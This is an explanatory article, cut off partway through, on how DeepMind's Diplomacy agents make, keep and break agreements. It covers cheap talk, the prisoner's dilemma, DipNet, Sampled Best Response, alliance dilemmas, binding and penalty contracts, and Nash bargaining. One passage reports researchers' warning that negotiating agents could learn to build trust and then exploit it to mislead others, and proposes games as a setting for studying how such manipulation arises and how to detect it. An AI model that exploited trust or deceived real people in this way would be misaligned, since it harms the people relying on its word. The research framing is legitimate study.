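# How DeepMind's Diplomacy agents keep, break and punish breaches of agreements

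## Diplomacy and why its agreements do not bind

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer designed it in the 1950s and published it in 1959. Players spend much of their time negotiating alliances and joint attacks, but they then write their moves in secret and are free to break their promises. Computer scientists have worked on programs for the game since the 1980s. More recently, researchers have used it to study what artificial agents that learn to pursue a goal do when they could gain by breaking an agreement. The central experiments come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave trained agents a way to agree on moves in advance, through contracts, then let some agents break those contracts and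 others retaliate. How much an agent gains or loses by breaking an agreement in such an experiment depends heavily on the rules of the game.

### The board and the orders

Each player runs one of seven powers: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia or Turkey. The board is a map of provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the official rulebook, a power that controls 18 centres, a majority, wins. The surviving players can also agree to share a draw equally. A power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls, so when it takes a centre from a neighbour, it usually gains a unit and the neighbour loses one. Six powers start with three centres and Russia with four, which leaves twelve unclaimed. Once players have taken those, a power can grow only by taking centres from other powers.

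Each turn begins with negotiation. Every player then writes an order for each of their units, and all the players reveal their orders at the same time. The only element of chance is the random draw that assigns the powers, so when a plan fails, it is always because of somebody's order.

All units are equally strong, and a province holds only one at a time. A unit attacking alone therefore cannot push out a unit that stays where it is, and two units that try to enter the same province block each other. Players call this a bounce. To get past it, a unit needs support from another unit, which gives up its own move for the turn to add its strength to the attack. The two units may belong to different players.

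Suppose France has an army in Paris and wants to move it to Burgundy, a neighboring province, while Germany is trying to move an army there from Munich. The two armies are equally strong, so neither gets in. England has an army in Picardy, which also borders Burgundy. If England supports the French move, France attacks with a strength of two against one and takes the province. But France finds out whether England has supported it only when everyone reveals their orders. England could instead leave its army idle, in which case France wastes a turn, or support the German move, in which case Germany takes Burgundy. England could also quietly persuade Germany to stay in Munich and order its own army into Paris. The French army would then enter Burgundy unopposed, and the English army would take the undefended French capital.

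Defenders need help as well. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar fight in which France needs no foreign partner, because a second French army in Marseilles supports the move from Paris. Germany cannot stop that attack alone, but an Italian army in Piedmont can help by attacking Marseilles. Even if the Italian attack fails, it normally cancels the support from Marseilles, leaving France and Germany one against one. Anthony and colleagues write that the game is designed so that no player can win without help from others.

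Players who want to act together need to agree on specific moves. A player who orders a unit to support an attack must name the exact move it supports, and the support fails if the attacking unit goes somewhere else. Partners therefore have to tell each other their planned moves, which also gives each the information needed to betray the other.

### Press and cheap talk

Players call communication in Diplomacy "press". In the standard game, full-press Diplomacy, they talk or write freely, often in private. Researchers devised restricted-press Diplomacy, in which players can exchange only a fixed set of formal messages, so that programs could negotiate without handling ordinary language. No-press Diplomacy allows no communication. A player can still support another player's unit, but has to guess what that unit will do.

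The legal moves are the same in all three versions. Kramár and colleagues point out that players remain free to make any legal move whatever they have said, so negotiation affects a game only if it leads somebody to choose different orders. Under the rulebook, players may bargain, threaten, spread rumours and sign documents, but discussions and written agreements "do not bind a player". In one of its worked examples, the Russian player falsely tells Germany that a Russian army will leave Prussia. Germany orders an army into Prussia and a fleet into the province the German army would vacate, but the Russian army stays put, so neither German unit can move.

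Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines it as costless, non-binding and unverifiable messages that may still change what the listener believes. Promises in Diplomacy fit this definition, except that players can verify them later. Nobody can check a promise about the coming turn before writing orders, but anyone who heard it can check it a few minutes later, when the players reveal their orders. Players can then respond to a broken promise, although they can no longer prevent the harm it caused.

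Messages can carry information even when nothing binds the sender to them. The extreme exception is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives this as a case where messages are uninformative in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no player would do better by changing strategy alone. Informative messages become possible when interests partly align. Only one player can win Diplomacy outright, so the seven players are rivals, but any two of them can do well for a time at the expense of a third.

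### A promise with a temptation to break it

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement about what the speaker intends to do. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. If two friends want to eat together, "I'm going to the second restaurant" passes both tests, because a lie would leave the speaker eating alone. Some agreements in Diplomacy are close to this. If two allies would otherwise bounce in an empty province that neither badly needs, both gain from settling who goes in.

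Other promises fail both tests. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto work on a joint project and each promises to work hard. The table gives Susan's payoff first and Roberto's second. "Keeps" means working hard and "breaks" means slacking.

| | Roberto keeps | Roberto breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan keeps** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan breaks** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If Roberto keeps his promise, Susan gets 7 by keeping hers and 8 by breaking it. If he breaks his, she gets 5 by keeping hers and 6 by breaking it. Breaking her promise gains her one point either way, and the same is true for Roberto. Both therefore break their promises and get 6, instead of the 7 they would each have got by keeping them. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not solve it, because Susan wants Roberto to believe her whatever she plans to do, and his belief gives her no reason to follow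 through. England's promise to support France into Burgundy can create the same problem if England stands to gain more from taking an undefended Paris than from keeping France's goodwill.

Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests, and that players in experiments with moderate stakes often act as if they value mutual cooperation for its own sake. An agent built only to win has neither tendency unless its designers add it.

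### Repetition and the last round

The calculation changes when the same two people expect to meet again, because each can make their later behaviour depend on what the other does now. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The players sometimes cooperated, although equilibrium theory predicted that they would defect (break faith) in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician John Nash sent the experimenters comments that contained much of the later theory, including a strategy now known as GRIM, in which a player cooperates until the other defects once, then defects for ever.

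How well the threat works depends on how likely the game is to continue. Let *w* be the probability, after each round, that there will be another. Against a GRIM player, keeping every promise in Susan's game is worth 7 + 7*w* + 7*w*² + ... = 7/(1 − *w*). Breaking the first promise yields 8 at once and 6 in every later round, which is worth 8 + 6*w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping is at least as good when *w* is one half or more. When *w* is lower, the extra point in the first round outweighs the expected later losses, so even permanent punishment does not deter a breach.

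Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move, so a player who breaks one promise and then makes amends suffers one round of retaliation. If Susan breaks a promise once against tit-for-tat, she gets 8 and then 5 instead of 7 and 7. She gains one point for certain and loses two with probability *w*, so with these payoffs the threshold is again one half. Tit-for-tat had won computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, and he and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton made it famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). Their paper showed that a population using the strategy can resist strategies that exploit cooperation if the chance of meeting again is high enough.

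Both strategies rely on later rounds in which to punish a breach. Suppose instead that Susan and Roberto know they will play exactly ten rounds, and that Roberto plays GRIM. If Susan breaks her promise in round five, she gains one point and then loses one in each of the five remaining rounds. If she waits until round nine, the gain and the loss cancel out. If she waits until round ten, she keeps the extra point because Roberto has no later round in which to punish her.

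Roberto can work this out too. If he expects Susan to defect in round ten whatever happens, he has no reason to hold back in that round himself. Nothing either of them does in round nine can then affect round ten, so both should defect in round nine, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. It makes the strong assumption that each player is certain that the other is rational, and certain that the other is equally certain about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in practice people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. So people do act on the weakening of the threat near the end, but the full collapse of cooperation is mostly a theoretical result. Human Diplomacy players also sometimes keep their word until one decisive late betrayal.

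### Why one game of Diplomacy is not a repeated game

A game of Diplomacy resembles a repeated game, because it lasts many turns and the same players negotiate before each one. In the theory of repeated games, however, players face the same table of payoffs in every round, and Kramár and colleagues note that their setting differs in this respect. In Diplomacy the position changes each turn, and so does the gain from breaking an agreement. A breach may gain a player nothing in the spring but two supply centres in the fall. A player can therefore keep an agreement while breaking it would gain little, then break it on a turn when the gain is large.

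In Diplomacy, a breach can also reduce or remove the victim's means of punishing it. Roberto can retaliate just as well after Susan breaks her first promise as before, but a Diplomacy player who loses two centres to a treacherous ally has two fewer units to retaliate with, and a player with no centres or units left is out of the game.

A Diplomacy player who retaliates also takes a risk, because sending armies after a traitor may leave a border open to somebody else. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, answering defection with defection is the best available reply, earning 6 instead of 5. The other Diplomacy players might join in the punishment, but they may not know that a promise was broken. They can see every order, but the promise may have been made in a private conversation, and the victim's complaint is itself cheap talk.

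Unless the players have agreed on a limit, nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last, so backward induction has no fixed starting point. But the players bring about the end of the game themselves and can see it approaching. A power with 16 centres that takes two more from an ally in the fall wins, and the ally has no later turn in which to respond. According to the rulebook, a player who hopes to win "must eventually stand alone". Two allies can share a draw, but only one of them can win outright, so an alliance whose members both want to win has to end at some point.

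### Policies, value functions and win rates

A Diplomacy player, whether human or program, has to estimate the consequences of breaking a promise, whereas Susan can read them from a table. A single turn allows between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ combinations of orders, compared with fewer than a hundred legal moves in a chess position, so no computer can search through them all. The DeepMind agents rely on two functions, both neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers.

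The first is the policy, which takes the position on the board and returns a probability for each set of orders the agent might give. Probabilities are more useful than a single best answer because orders are simultaneous and an opponent could exploit an agent that always did the same thing. The second is the value function, which takes a position and estimates each player's chance of winning. With both, an agent can consider a set of orders, draw likely orders for the other players from the policy, work out the resulting position from the rules and estimate its value with the value function. It can compare keeping an agreement with breaking it in the same way. The comparison reflects later retaliation only as far as the value function does, and an estimate based on the board alone leaves out any grudge another player may hold.

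To test whether a behaviour helps agents win, researchers have them play thousands of games and measure each agent's win rate, the share of its games that it wins. If every game ends with a winner, seven equally strong players would each win one game in seven, or about 14.3%. When two kinds of agent play in the same game, Kramár and colleagues divide the average win rate of one kind by that of the other. A ratio of one means that neither kind has an advantage. If one agent of the first kind plays six of the second and the ratio is two, that agent wins 25% of the games and each of its opponents wins 12.5%.

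## Silent agents and the first contracts for learning agents, up to 2020

### Programs that negotiated by rule

Early Diplomacy programs negotiated, and at least one also broke agreements. *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations*, by Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, describes Diplomat, a program from the late 1980s that played against people. Diplomat sent and received messages in a formal language, such as a proposal that England and France cooperate against Germany. It kept a table of its agreements and tried to estimate how loyal each other player was. Its behavior depended on "personality" settings for aggressiveness, loyalty and willingness to take risks, which the programmers could set at the start and the program could change during play.

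Kraus and colleagues report that Diplomat broke agreements much as human players do. In 92% of the 63 agreements they examined, it correctly predicted whether its ally meant to keep the deal. That figure is hard to interpret because they do not report how many of the 63 the allies kept. If the allies kept nearly all of them, always predicting that the ally would keep the deal would have been about as accurate. A later account of the same program, *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995), lists keeping or breaking promises among the essential skills for playing well. But people wrote the rules that led Diplomat to break promises, so its behaviour cannot show whether an agent would come to break them by learning to win.

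Rule-based negotiation did not improve much over the following decades. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest for negotiating programs, included Diplomacy in 2017 and 2018. Dave de Jonge and colleagues reported in *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (2018) that no entry did significantly better than a program that did not negotiate. They also gave experimental evidence that coalitions matter in the game, which suggests that the entrants' methods were at fault.

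### DipNet and what self-play did to cooperation

In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues set negotiation aside and trained a neural network, DipNet, to imitate human players. Their dataset of 156,468 games contained only the orders, although players had exchanged private messages in about two thirds of the games. DipNet takes in the current board and the orders from the previous movement turn, which show who has been helping or attacking whom, and produces orders one unit at a time. It easily beat the rule-based programs. One DipNet agent won 28.9% of its games against six copies of Albert, until then the strongest program, while one Albert won 5.8% against six copies of DipNet.

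Players who cannot talk can still signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit to propose an alliance. Some sites accept impossible orders, so a Russian player might order an army in St Petersburg to support an attack from Paris on London, to suggest that France attack England.

Paquette and colleagues measured how well players worked together by calculating the share of orders supporting another power's unit without which the attack or defence would have failed. In human games, this share was 7.7% without communication, 12.1% with only public messages and 23.6% where players could talk privately. Non-binding messages were therefore associated with much better coordination, but these games were not a controlled experiment, and the players may have differed in other ways.

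DipNet learned some of this ability by imitating people, and 10.2% of its supports for other powers changed the outcome. Paquette and colleagues then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays many games and shifts its policy towards moves that earned more reward. They used self-play, with copies of the network playing all seven powers. The agent's overall rating hardly changed. It supported other powers more often, but only 5.3% of those supports changed the outcome, so training for reward had eroded some of the cooperation the network had learned from people.

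### Sampled Best Response

Anthony and colleagues wanted a form of reinforcement learning that would make a Diplomacy agent clearly stronger than an imitator. They built it around the idea of a best response, the policy that earns a player the most against given policies for everybody else. An exact calculation is out of reach in Diplomacy, so Sampled Best Response, or SBR, approximates one for a single turn. For an agent playing France, it works as follows:

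1. Draw *B* sets of orders for the other six players from a "base policy", which represents how the agent expects them to play. Each set is a base profile.
2. Draw *C* candidate sets of orders for France from a "candidate policy".
3. Combine each candidate with each base profile, apply the rules to find the resulting position, and let the value function estimate France's prospects there.
4. Average each candidate's estimates and choose the candidate with the highest average.

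In symbols, the estimated value of a candidate *c* in position *s* is

*Q*(*c*) = (1/*B*) × [*v*(*T*(*s*, *c*, *b*₁)) + ... + *v*(*T*(*s*, *c*, *b_B*))],

where *b*₁ to *b_B* are the base profiles, *T* gives the position that results from everybody's orders, and *v* is the value function's estimate for France. During training, Anthony and colleagues used two base profiles and sixteen candidates.

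In an invented example of the calculation, Germany attacks Burgundy in one base profile and stays in Munich in the other. France is comparing two ways to move its army from Paris to Burgundy, either with support from its army in Marseilles or alone, which frees the Marseilles army to go to Spain.

| | Germany attacks Burgundy | Germany stays in Munich | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lone move** | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
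| **Supported move** | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.185 |

SBR chooses the supported move. It tests every candidate against the same base profiles so that the choice doesn't depend on which profiles each candidate happens to face. If it had tested the lone move only against a passive Germany and the supported move only against an aggressive one, it would have compared 0.21 with 0.19 and picked the lone move.

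SBR has some obvious limits. It cannot find a good move that the candidate policy never proposes. It searches one turn ahead and leaves everything after that to the value function. It also draws the other players' orders without regard to the candidate under test, so France cannot count on England to join a particular plan. That is a fair assumption in a silent game, where England has no way of knowing the plan. (In the 2022 experiments, a contract restricts which moves SBR may draw.)

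The agents' memory was also short. Their networks took in the current board, the board at the last movement turn and the orders given since then. An agent could therefore react to an attack it had just suffered but had no record of who had attacked it several game years earlier.

### From search back to networks

Anthony and colleagues turned SBR into a training method called best response policy iteration. They began with a policy and a value function trained on human games, much like DipNet. The agents then played games among themselves, choosing their moves with SBR. The researchers used these games to train a new policy network to predict SBR's moves and a new value network to predict the results. They then ran SBR again with the new networks.

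Each round trains a network on the results of a search so that it can produce similar moves without searching. The new policy then supplies better candidate moves for the next round, and the new value function evaluates them more accurately.

Agents received a reward of 1 for winning. Because they had no way to agree on a draw, the researchers also ended games at random, with a 5% chance each game year after the first two, and then gave each power a reward equal to its share of the controlled supply centres. Agents received no reward for helping another player unless the help led to centres or a win.

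Training each new policy to beat the last one can go round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock again. A standard remedy is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the whole history of the opponents' strategies instead of the most recent one. Anthony and colleagues compared three versions of their method:

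- **Iterated Best Response (IBR)** responds only to the latest policy.
- **FPPI-1** trains its network to imitate the average of all the best responses found so far. The network therefore goes on imitating early and possibly weak play.
- **FPPI-2** trains its network only on the newest best response. To represent the opponents, it picks a past network at random and draws all of their orders from it.

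They first tested the ideas on Colonel Blotto, a small game in which players divide coins among several fields and the player with the most coins on a field wins it. Any fixed division of coins loses to some other division. When IBR used exact best responses, it made no progress, because each new strategy was as easy to beat as the last. It did much better with SBR, whose random draws lead to varied play. In Diplomacy, too, IBR improved steadily, and nearly every saved version beat all the earlier ones.

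### Strong play that was still easy to exploit

Anthony and colleagues compared the finished agents by putting one agent of one kind into games with six of another. A win scored 1, and if a game ran out of time, the survivors split the point equally. The single agent's scores were accurate to within half a percentage point.

| Single agent | Against six DipNet | Against six FPPI-1 | Against six IBR | Against six FPPI-2 |
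|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DipNet (imitation)** | 14.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| **FPPI-1** | 26.4% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| **IBR** | 20.7% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| **FPPI-2** | 19.4% | 22.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

Each of the three new agents scored above the equal share of 14.3% when playing against six imitators, while a single imitator playing against six of the new agents scored almost nothing. FPPI-2 was the strongest against the other new agents, but FPPI-1 did best against DipNet, so an agent's ranking depended partly on its opponents.

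The researchers then looked for ways to beat their own agents. An exploiter used SBR against six copies of a trained agent. It drew the base profiles from that agent's policy, took candidate moves from both that policy and the imitator, and judged positions with the agent's value function. The strongest exploiters won 48% of their games, more than three times an equal share. They knew only what their opponents tended to do, not what they would do on a given turn. A player with an agreement knows more, because it includes a partner's planned move for the coming turn.

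Training hardly weakened the strongest exploits, but it did reduce the success of "few-shot" exploiters, which saw only a handful of the agent's sampled moves and relied on unrelated networks for everything else. Anthony and colleagues warn against reading too much into the few-shot measure, because a group of agents could score well on it without playing well if they all followed prearranged moves and united against any agent that departed from them.

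Training also made the agents less peaceful than the human imitator, with fewer turns at peace between powers close enough to attack each other. Their relations were about as stable from one turn to the next, however, and they supported other powers' attacks more often. They could work together without talking, then attack a neighbour they had just supported. Because the agents could not make promises, such attacks broke no agreement, though they may look like treachery to a human observer.

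Anthony and colleagues warned that future agents able to talk might learn to establish trust and then exploit it to mislead other players and gain an advantage. They thought their work might help others build manipulative agents, and suggested using games like Diplomacy as a contained setting for studying how manipulation arises and how to detect it. They also argued that an agent playing at human level would have to keep its dealings with others mutually beneficial despite the incentive to exploit their trust.

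Silent play improved again four months later, when *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reported an agent that used equilibrium search to play at human level. Learning entirely without human games proved less reliable. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) described DORA, an agent trained this way, which was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did poorly in the seven-player game when the other players were not copies of itself.

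### Alliance dilemmas

Several of the same DeepMind researchers were meanwhile studying agreements in much smaller games. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) asked why learning agents fail to form alliances even when an alliance would benefit them. In a zero-sum game with three or more players, such as Diplomacy, two players can still gain together at the expense of the rest.

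Their definition starts from a social dilemma, a two-player situation like Susan and Roberto's. A player's payoff is *R* when both cooperate, *P* when both defect, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector. The situation is a social dilemma if *R* is greater than both *P* and *S*, and at least one of two temptations exists. One is greed, where *T* is greater than *R*, so betraying a cooperative partner yields more than cooperating. The other is fear, where *P* is greater than *S*, so a player who expects betrayal does better by defecting too. Susan and Roberto's payoffs (*T* = 8, *R* = 7, *P* = 6, *S* = 5) create both temptations.

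An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma that two players face inside a larger zero-sum game, given what the remaining players are doing. Hughes and colleagues illustrate it with Odd One Out, in which three players each pick one of two actions. A player whose choice differs from both of the others wins the whole prize, and if all three choose alike they share it. Suppose that one stubborn player always picks the same action. The other two, here called Anna and Ben, then face these payoffs, with Anna's first:

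| | Ben matches the stubborn player | Ben differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna matches** | 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Anna differs** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Ben matches the stubborn player, Anna can win the whole prize by differing, and Ben can do the same if Anna matches. Both are therefore tempted to differ, but if both do, the stubborn player is the odd one out and wins. Anna and Ben would do best as a team if each matched three quarters of the time, which would give each of them 3/8 of the prize on average. Hughes and colleagues simulated agents that adjust their policies step by step towards higher reward, and the two learners tended towards never matching, which left them with nothing.

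In a second game, Matching, a player who chooses differently from the other two loses, and those two split the prize. Anna and Ben can get half each if they both oppose the stubborn player, but if only one of them does, that player gets nothing. This risk is enough to prevent the alliance. Unless the learners began with the best joint policy, they ended up copying the stubborn player and getting a third each.

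To estimate how common such situations are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player. They fixed one player's policy in eleven ways, from never choosing the first action to always choosing it, and checked whether the other two players then faced a social dilemma. In 54% of the games, at least one of the eleven policies produced such a dilemma. This figure applies to small symmetric games and does not estimate how often players face such a choice in Diplomacy, but it does show that alliance dilemmas can arise under simple rules.

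### The Gifting game

Hughes and colleagues then moved to Gifting, a game with many turns. Each of three players starts with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. When all fifteen are gone, whoever has received the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it.

If everyone throws every chip away, all three players finish with no chips and each gets a third of the prize. Two players who swap chips can leave the third behind and get half each. But a player does even better by receiving a chip and giving none back, since giving a chip only strengthens a rival. The game also has a known last turn, so by backward induction nobody has a reason to give a chip in the hope of getting one back.

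Three agents that learned independently soon reached that result. At first they sometimes gave at random, but they stopped giving entirely during training, and every game ended in a three-way draw.

The researchers then replaced one learner with a simple program that copied whatever the first learner did, much like tit-for-tat. The first learner now discovered that it got chips back when it gave chips to this program, and the pair reached two-way draws. The learning method could therefore learn to cooperate with a partner that already rewarded cooperation, but the learners did not become such partners on their own.

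### Contracts that bind

A contract can replace the dependable partner. In the first version Hughes and colleagues tried, each agent can make an offer at every step, naming a partner, an action for that partner and an action it will take in return. If two agents make matching offers, the contract becomes binding, and the game software removes every other action from their choices so that neither can break it.

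Each agent had one neural network with separate outputs for moves and for contract offers, and it learned both from the game's rewards alone. In the first experiments, two agents that could make contracts played against one that could not. The two learned to trade chips and consistently shared the prize, leaving the third with nothing.

When all three agents could make contracts, they competed for partners. Rewards fluctuated as different pairs reached agreement, but during training the agents signed more contracts and threw away fewer chips. In 50 games played after training, players who signed more contracts for gifts tended to finish with more chips. The total prize was still 1, so each successful alliance reduced the reward of the player left out.

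### Contracts that carry a penalty

Because removing an agent's other options is a drastic way to make it keep a promise, Hughes and colleagues tried a second version, closer to contract law. An agent that signed a contract had six steps to take the promised action but remained free not to take it. If it failed to do so in time, it received a penalty of −1. It could sign another contract only after fulfilling or breaking the current one.

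This caused a problem early in training. Agents that still act almost at random break most of their contracts, so they learn that signing leads to penalties. By the time they can play sensibly, they have stopped making offers. The researchers solved this with what they call a "trembling hand". During training, the software regularly picked a random contract between two free agents and made each of them propose it with a probability of at least one half. Agents therefore kept entering contracts long enough to learn that they could avoid the penalty by keeping their promises.

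At first the agents used contracts to agree that both would throw chips away. Later they learned to use contracts to exchange gifts, and pairs began to share the prize while the third player got nothing. These results come from games played with the trembling hand switched off, so by then the agents were signing contracts without being forced to.

They still gave fewer chips than agents under binding contracts. Hughes and colleagues think this is probably because agents did not always keep their agreements, which left some of the original greed and fear in place. Greed is a weak explanation for the breaches themselves, because a whole game is worth at most 1 and the penalty for breaking even one contract is as large as the most an agent could gain by it. The remaining breaches may come from imperfect learning, and the risk of a partner's mistake would still give an agent some reason to hold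 back chips.

In both versions, the software detected or prevented every breach, and no player had to give up anything to punish another. Diplomacy has no such enforcer, so players must give something up themselves to retaliate. Hughes and colleagues left open how a system of contracts might arise and last among learning agents without outside enforcement.

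## How the 2022 agents made deals when deals were binding

Kramár and colleagues at first set aside the problem of enforcement. Their Baseline Negotiators make contracts and always keep them, because each agent restricts itself to moves that its contracts allow. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes these agents as "bound by their agreements", although the game itself does not enforce the contracts, as the software did in Gifting. The researchers could therefore later build agents that ignored the restriction and leave the rest of the game unchanged.

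DeepMind took the policy and value function of its silent agents and, without training them further, added hand-written negotiation algorithms. A negotiating agent and a silent one therefore have the same playing skill and differ only in whether they can make contracts. The drawback is that the networks were not trained to play under a contract.

### A contract as two sets of allowed moves

In this work a move means a player's complete set of orders for one turn. If *i* and *j* are two players, a contract between them is a pair

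*D* = (*R_i*, *R_j*),

where *R_i* is the set of moves that player *i* may still make and *R_j* is the corresponding set for player *j*. Any legal move outside a player's set is a deviation. A contract covers only the coming turn, so two players who want a lasting alliance have to agree again every turn.

The sets can be large or small. In one example from Kramár and colleagues, the Red player may not move its unit in Ruhr to Burgundy and must move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles, while the Green player must move its unit in Brest to Gascony. Both can order their other units freely. If each set contains a single move, the contract fixes every order that both players will give.

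To predict what a player will do under a contract, an agent adapts that player's policy. It sets the probability of every forbidden move to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. For an allowed move *a* in position *s*,

π^*R*(*s*, *a*) = π(*s*, *a*) / (the sum of π(*s*, *a*′) over all moves *a*′ in *R*).

Suppose a French army in Burgundy has three likely orders, and France agrees not to attack Germany. These invented probabilities show the effect:

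| Order for the army in Burgundy | Before the contract | Under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack Munich** | 50% | 0% |
| **Move to Marseilles** | 30% | 60% |
| **Stay in Burgundy** | 20% | 40% |

The remaining probabilities add up to 50%, so each of them doubles. Moving to Marseilles is still one and a half times as likely as staying put. This forecast is crude, because peace with Germany might be a good reason to leave the border, and rescaling doesn't account for that. The agent partly makes up for this when it picks its own move, because it runs SBR, the silent agents' search procedure, on the restricted policy and so compares the values of several allowed moves.

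SBR also benefits from the partner's side of the contract. A Baseline Negotiator draws its partner's orders from the partner's restricted policy, so it doesn't prepare for attacks that the contract forbids.

### Peace by mutual proposal

Kramár and colleagues tested two protocols, which are rules for how agents make offers and when a contract takes effect. The simpler one, Mutual Proposal, allows only one possible contract between any two players. Each player chooses which of the others to propose it to, and it takes effect if both players in a pair propose it. If only one does, both remain free to make any move.

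In the Diplomacy experiments the contract was peace. A player breaks the peace if one of its units does any of the following:

- tries to move into a province that the partner occupies
- enters or stays in a supply centre that the partner owns
- helps another unit to do either of these things.

The rule about staying matters because a unit can occupy a centre before its player owns it, as ownership changes only after the fall turn. If a French army enters Munich in the spring and France then makes peace with Germany for the fall, the army has to leave.

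Peace still permits many unfriendly moves. France and Germany can both send armies to Burgundy if it is empty, and block each other there, because Burgundy is not a supply centre. Either can also mass units on the border for the following turn. Peace doesn't oblige countries to help each other either, so England could be at peace with France and still refuse to support a French attack.

A player can make peace with several others in the same turn. It must then choose a move that all of its contracts allow.

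### Deciding whether to offer peace

An agent decides whether to propose peace with an algorithm called Restriction Simulation Sampling, or RSS, which compares the coming turn with and without the contract. For France considering peace with Germany, it works as follows:

1. Draw a number of complete sets of orders for all seven players from their ordinary policies.
2. Work out the position that each set leads to, and average the value function's estimates of France's chance of winning.
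3. Go back to the same sets of orders. Wherever a French or German move breaks the peace, replace it with one that does not, and leave all the other orders alone.
4. Average France's estimated chances again, and propose peace if the new average is higher.

In an invented case with three samples, the calculation might look like this:

| What happens in the sample | France's value without peace | France's value with peace |
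|---|---|---|
| **Neither attacks the other** | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| **Germany attacks France** | 0.090 | 0.140 |
| **France attacks Germany** | 0.170 | 0.140 |
| **Average** | 0.137 | 0.143 |

France gives up a promising attack in the third sample, but it gains more from the attack that Germany gives up in the second, so it proposes peace. Germany makes the same comparison using its own chance of winning. If Germany expects to do better by fighting, it does not propose peace, and there is no contract.

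Reusing the orders keeps chance differences out of the comparison, as reusing base profiles does in SBR. In the first sample, the contract changes nothing, so the two columns are identical.

When France considers peace with Germany, RSS also makes the simplifying assumption that nobody else will reach an agreement, even though France may be about to sign with England and Italy as well. Each peace could look worthwhile by itself, but all three together could leave France with nobody to attack.

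### Exact moves by proposal and choice

The other protocol, Propose-Choose, lets players agree on exactly what each of them will do. For example, England can commit its army in Picardy to support the French move from Paris to Burgundy. Negotiation has two phases. In the Propose phase, each player may offer one contract to each of the other six, and in these experiments every contract names one complete move for each side. Each player may then have up to twelve open offers that involve it, six of its own and six from others.

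In the Choose phase, each player picks one of the proposed contracts. Two players have a deal only if they pick the same contract. If France picks England's offer while England picks a contract with Germany, France has no deal that turn. Seven players can make at most three deals, so at least one player always has no deal.

France and England may each offer the other a deal, then fail to agree only because they prefer different ones. To make this less common, Kramár and colleagues added an option for a player to say that it would accept either deal. If both players say so but rank the deals differently, the software picks one at random.

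Each player can sign only one contract, so players compete for partners. An offer that gives the proposer nearly all the benefit will usually lose to a better offer from another player. An agent therefore has to judge how much a deal is worth to the other side as well as to itself.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The agents make this judgement with a rule from game theory. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what deal two rational people should reach if they can gain by cooperating in more than one way. His answer depends on what each would get without a deal. Let *d*₁⁰ and *d*₂⁰ be those no-deal values, and let a possible deal give the two players *d*₁ and *d*₂. Among the deals that leave neither player worse off, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises

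(*d*₁ − *d*₁⁰) × (*d*₂ − *d*₂⁰).

Suppose France and England each have a 0.14 chance of winning if they make no deal, which is roughly an equal share. They can choose between two invented deals:

| | France's chance | England's chance | France's gain | England's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deal A** | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| **Deal B** | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |

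The rule selects Deal B. Deal A has the larger total gain, 0.07 against 0.06, but nearly all of it goes to France. Multiplying the gains favours deals that give both sides a solid reason to sign, and a deal that leaves one side no better off scores zero.

Nash did not simply propose the product as a fair compromise. He derived it from conditions that he thought any reasonable solution should meet:

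- The players never settle on a deal if another available deal is better for both.
- If their situations are identical, they gain equally.
- The units in which each player measures its own gains make no difference.
- If some of the deals they would have passed over become unavailable, their choice stays the same.

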